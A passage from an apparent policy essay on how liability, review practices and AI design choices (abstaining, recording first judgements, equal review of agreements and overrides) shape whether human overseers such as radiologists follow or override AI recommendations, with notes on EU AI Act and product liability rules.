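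The hardest cases are those where the physician had good reason to doubt the AI but followed it anyway. A law could limit protection to reasonable decisions, whether she followed the AI or overrode it. If most overrides in her field are bad, as they were in the bail court, broader protection for following the AI might reduce errors. But this would discourage overrides, and legislators should defend it as a way to do so.

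### Judging how the overseer decided

Protecting reasonable decisions means judging an overseer on whether she looked at the evidence, had a reason for her decision and recorded it, instead of on the outcome. This could reduce the override penalty, because an error would no longer count against her merely for contradicting the AI. It could also reduce the cover she gets from following the AI, because its agreement would not excuse her if she had never looked at the evidence. The best evidence that people will judge this way is that the mock jurors were more forgiving of a radiologist who had read the scan twice.

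Some proposals would add paperwork to following. An opinion piece, KevinMD's *AI in clinical documentation* (2026), argues that no AI-generated clinical recommendation should carry authority until a human has explicitly vouched for it in the record, with an audit trail that shows meaningful engagement. Many institutions instead ask for reasons only when someone overrides. McLaughlin and Spiess's model can show how the two burdens interact. If each override costs the overseer d_o in effort and each followed recommendation costs d_f, she takes the risky action on a risky recommendation when

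p ≤ (c_I + d_o − d_f) / (c_I + c_II)

If following and overriding the AI carry equal burdens, the burdens cancel out, and the overseer's threshold for overriding again depends only on the harms. A hospital could therefore ask for one sentence of reasoning on every case. Since overseers follow far more often than they override, this would mean much more writing than explaining only the overrides, and many of the sentences would probably become boilerplate.

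De Chiara and colleagues also analyse a legal version of judging the process, in which the developer pays for harm only if the expert checked the AI's answer, and otherwise the expert pays. This rule gives the expert a stronger reason to check than either simpler rule does. In some cases it leads to careful decisions and preserves the developer's incentive to improve the AI. However, once the AI is good enough that the expert stops checking, the developer owes nothing and stops investing.

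The rule can also reward checks that are only for show. If a court can see that an expert checked but not what she found, an expert with little reputation at stake may discover a hallucination, keep quiet and go ahead at the developer's expense. If the court can see what she found, she has a reason to check poorly. Suppose the risky action is harmful in only 10 percent of cases, the AI hallucinates half of the time and the other numbers stay the same. She would take the recommended risky action whatever a check revealed, so she would check only to shift the damages. An expert who catches only 20 percent of hallucinations would check, but one who catches 80 percent would not, because she would too often find the evidence that makes her liable.

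Judging outcomes avoids these problems because the court needs to know only what happened, and an overseer gains nothing from a check done only for show. Obidzinski and Oytana leave user negligence out of their model because nobody can observe how hard the user thought. But an outcome rule also punishes people for bad luck and invites hindsight bias. A process rule is therefore most useful where an honest check leaves evidence that is hard to fake, such as measurements that the AI did not supply.

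### Recommending less often

An AI's designer can reduce the damage from a penalty gap without changing what anyone gets blamed for. McLaughlin and Spiess show that if overseers follow one recommendation too readily, the AI should usually make it less often. For example, if radiologists fear dismissing a flagged bleed more than raising a false alarm, the AI should flag slightly fewer scans.

In the example with two random numbers, suppose that only wrong overrides of safe recommendations carry an added loss of 2. The AI normally recommends the safe action whenever M exceeds 1/2. The best cut-off is now 5/9, so safe recommendations fall from 50 to 44 percent of cases. The overseer knows about the change and treats each safe recommendation as slightly stronger evidence.

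Moving the cut-off lowers the error rate only slightly, from 14.1 to 13.9 percent, compared with 12.5 percent with no penalty. Even if the added loss were unlimited, moving the cut-off to 2/3 would reduce the error rate only from 18.8 to 16.7 percent. If both recommendations carry the same added loss, moving the cut-off does not help. McLaughlin and Spiess prove the general result only for small penalties and under conditions that include independent human and machine information.

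Their analysis also shows that the best advice can differ from the best decision, even without a penalty. If a missed bad case did nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the AI in this example, deciding alone, would choose the safe action whenever M exceeded 0.1. As an adviser, it should recommend the safe action only when M exceeds 0.5, because that gives a competent overseer more information. But if the overseer followed this advice without thinking, the expected harm would be almost three times as high as if the AI had recommended what it would have done alone. Tuning an AI for an attentive overseer is therefore risky when its designers do not know how attentive the overseer is.

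McLaughlin and Spiess also propose that the AI say "don't know" when it is least certain. The overseer then knows that the case is close and has no recommendation to override. The table applies this idea to the same example, assuming that both kinds of wrong override carry the same added loss and that the AI says "don't know" in the best possible set of cases.

| Added loss for a wrong override | Error rate with a recommendation in every case | Error rate with "don't know" allowed | Share of cases with no recommendation |
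| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.5% | 8.3% | 33% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 9.6% | 38% |
| Without limit | 25.0% | 12.5% | 50% |

Letting the assistant withhold a recommendation helps even without a penalty, because three possible messages carry more information than two. It helps more when the penalty is large. With an unlimited penalty, the overseer never overrides a recommendation, but she still uses her own judgement in the half of cases where the assistant doesn't give one.

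Withholding can also reduce errors when the overseer would otherwise see a full risk score, although it deprives her of information. In McLaughlin and Spiess's second example, an overseer with a penalty of 2 always does what the score suggests and errs in 37.5 percent of cases. If the AI withholds the middle half of its scores, those indicating a risk between 37.5 and 62.5 percent, her error rate falls to 34.4 percent. The lowest rate possible with all the information is 33.3 percent. Withholding the same scores from an overseer with no penalty would raise her error rate only from 33.3 to 33.9 percent, since middling scores give her little information.

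These gains assume that nobody blames the radiologist for decisions she makes when the AI withholds its output. If a bleed detector marks only suspected bleeds, she may read an unmarked scan as cleared, so the AI would need a distinct signal for uncertainty. A lawyer might also obtain a score that the AI had calculated but not shown, and tell the jury that the hospital's own software had calculated a 60 percent risk. The radiologist would then still face the penalty for overriding the AI, without having had the score to help her decide.

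### Recording a first judgement

A hospital can ask the radiologist to record her own reading before the AI's result appears. Evidence that she formed her opinion independently may reduce the penalty if she then overrides the AI. The record may also reduce her protection from blame if her first reading was correct and she abandoned it to follow the AI.

Some experimental evidence supports making people think before they accept an AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several designs that do this, including one that asked people to decide before seeing the answer. These designs reduced overreliance more than explanations of the AI's answers did, but people liked them less. The intensive-care physicians who rejected most of the unsafe doses had also committed to their own doses first, though the study did not test what they would have done without that step. Neither experiment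 varied blame, so they are better evidence that early judgements reduce automation bias than that they close the penalty gap.

Making an early judgement can leave someone reluctant to change it, and a radiologist who knows that the AI's reading will follow may rush her own. She might also stick to a doubtful opinion, or record a vague one, for fear of leaving evidence that she was right before she deferred to the AI. A hospital could reduce that fear by treating a change of mind as normal and asking only for the reason.

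First judgements also give the hospital information that a list of overrides could not. In the example with two random numbers, the overseer's own answer disagrees with the AI's in half of cases. With no penalty, she switches to the AI's answer in half of these disagreements, and 25 percent of the switches are wrong. With a penalty of 2, she switches in three quarters of them, and 37.5 percent are wrong.

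### Reviewing agreements as well as overrides

Wrongly overriding the AI is penalized more than wrongly following it, partly because wrong overrides are more likely to be discovered. A hospital can remove that part of the gap by reviewing decisions that follow the AI at the same rate as decisions that override it.

Reviewing overrides and agreements at the same rate need not take more work. In the earlier example of a hospital that reviews every override but only one agreement in ten, radiologists overrode in 4.5 percent of cases. For every 1,000 decisions, the hospital would therefore review 45 overrides and about 95 agreements. If it chose the same 140 reviews at random from all decisions, it would cover 14 percent of overrides and 14 percent of agreements. If radiologists responded only to the chance of detection, the error rate would fall from 20.9 to 12.5 percent. The argument for equal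 review rests on this calculation, so a hospital that tries it should measure whether overrides increase and whether they are good decisions.

Random review is inefficient when the AI is very accurate. If the AI errs on 1 percent of scans, 100 reviewed agreements will contain about one error at most. A hospital that records radiologists' first judgements could focus on cases where the radiologist changed her mind to match the AI. But it would need to review overrides at the same higher rate, or it would start to penalise agreement instead. The hospital could also plant known errors, as Yin and colleagues suggest.

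Reviewers who see the AI's result may side with it, and they would then approve decisions that followed the AI's errors and fault correct overrides. They should therefore form an opinion without seeing either the AI's answer or the radiologist's, preferably with later scans or surgical findings to check against. Random samples do not cover patients' complaints or lawsuits, so the difference in penalties in court would remain.

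### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI, which includes many systems used in medicine, hiring and the courts. Developers must design these systems so that overseers can understand the systems' capabilities and limits, interpret their output, and stop them. Overseers must also be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output, in any situation. The article specifically requires that they be able to remain aware of automation bias. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from surveillance cameras, it generally requires two people to confirm a match separately.

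The article was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying this until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 at the latest for AI in products such as medical devices. So a hospital may not have to comply yet.

Article 14 gives the overseer the power to override the AI but does not protect her if she overrides it wrongly. Article 26 comes closer to protecting her, because it requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. One could argue that a worker who will lose her job for departing from an AI's forecast lacks that authority. But neither article sets a standard for blaming her or forbids an employer to review overrides more strictly than agreements. Awareness of automation bias is not enough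 to solve this problem, since a penalty can make even an overseer without that bias follow the AI too often.

The requirement also fits some systems better than others. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that reviewing each action of an AI agent would defeat the purpose of using one, while reviewing broad patterns afterwards comes too late to prevent some harms. They want the person in charge to set rules, values and conditions for escalation before the agent starts, then inspect the results and revise the instructions. Their example is an agent that handles a research leader's letters and appointments, and passes messages to her under conditions she has chosen.

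Under this approach, she would have to answer for how she had set up the agent, even if she was not at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions. Baum and colleagues mean a moral duty to explain herself, which is different from legal liability. She could not excuse an error by saying that the agent had made it. She would also have to decide less often, in the moment, whether to contradict the agent. However, she might overestimate her control, and her instructions could fail because she wrote them badly, the system translated them badly, or the agent did not follow them.

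Compensation for injuries falls under different rules. The EU revised its Product Liability Directive in October 2024 to cover software, including AI. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the revised directive into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. An injured person can claim from the manufacturer of a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes because someone else, such as a doctor, also contributed to the injury.

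The directive still lets the patient sue the doctor under national law, but it may slightly widen the penalty gap. If a doctor follows a defective AI, the patient can also sue another, probably richer party, which may take some pressure off the doctor. If the doctor overrides an AI that was right, the product was not at fault, so the patient can sue only the doctor or the hospital. The size of this effect will depend on how often courts treat a wrong answer as a defect, since an AI that errs on 1 percent of scans may still be as safe as people are entitled to expect.

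The EU had also planned an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault in some claims over harm caused by AI, including claims against its users. The Commission withdrew the proposal in February 2025. How much blame a European doctor faces for following or overriding an AI therefore still depends mostly on national courts. In Germany, it also depends on medical experts like those in Tacconelli and colleagues' experiment, who rated overriding doctors slightly lower.
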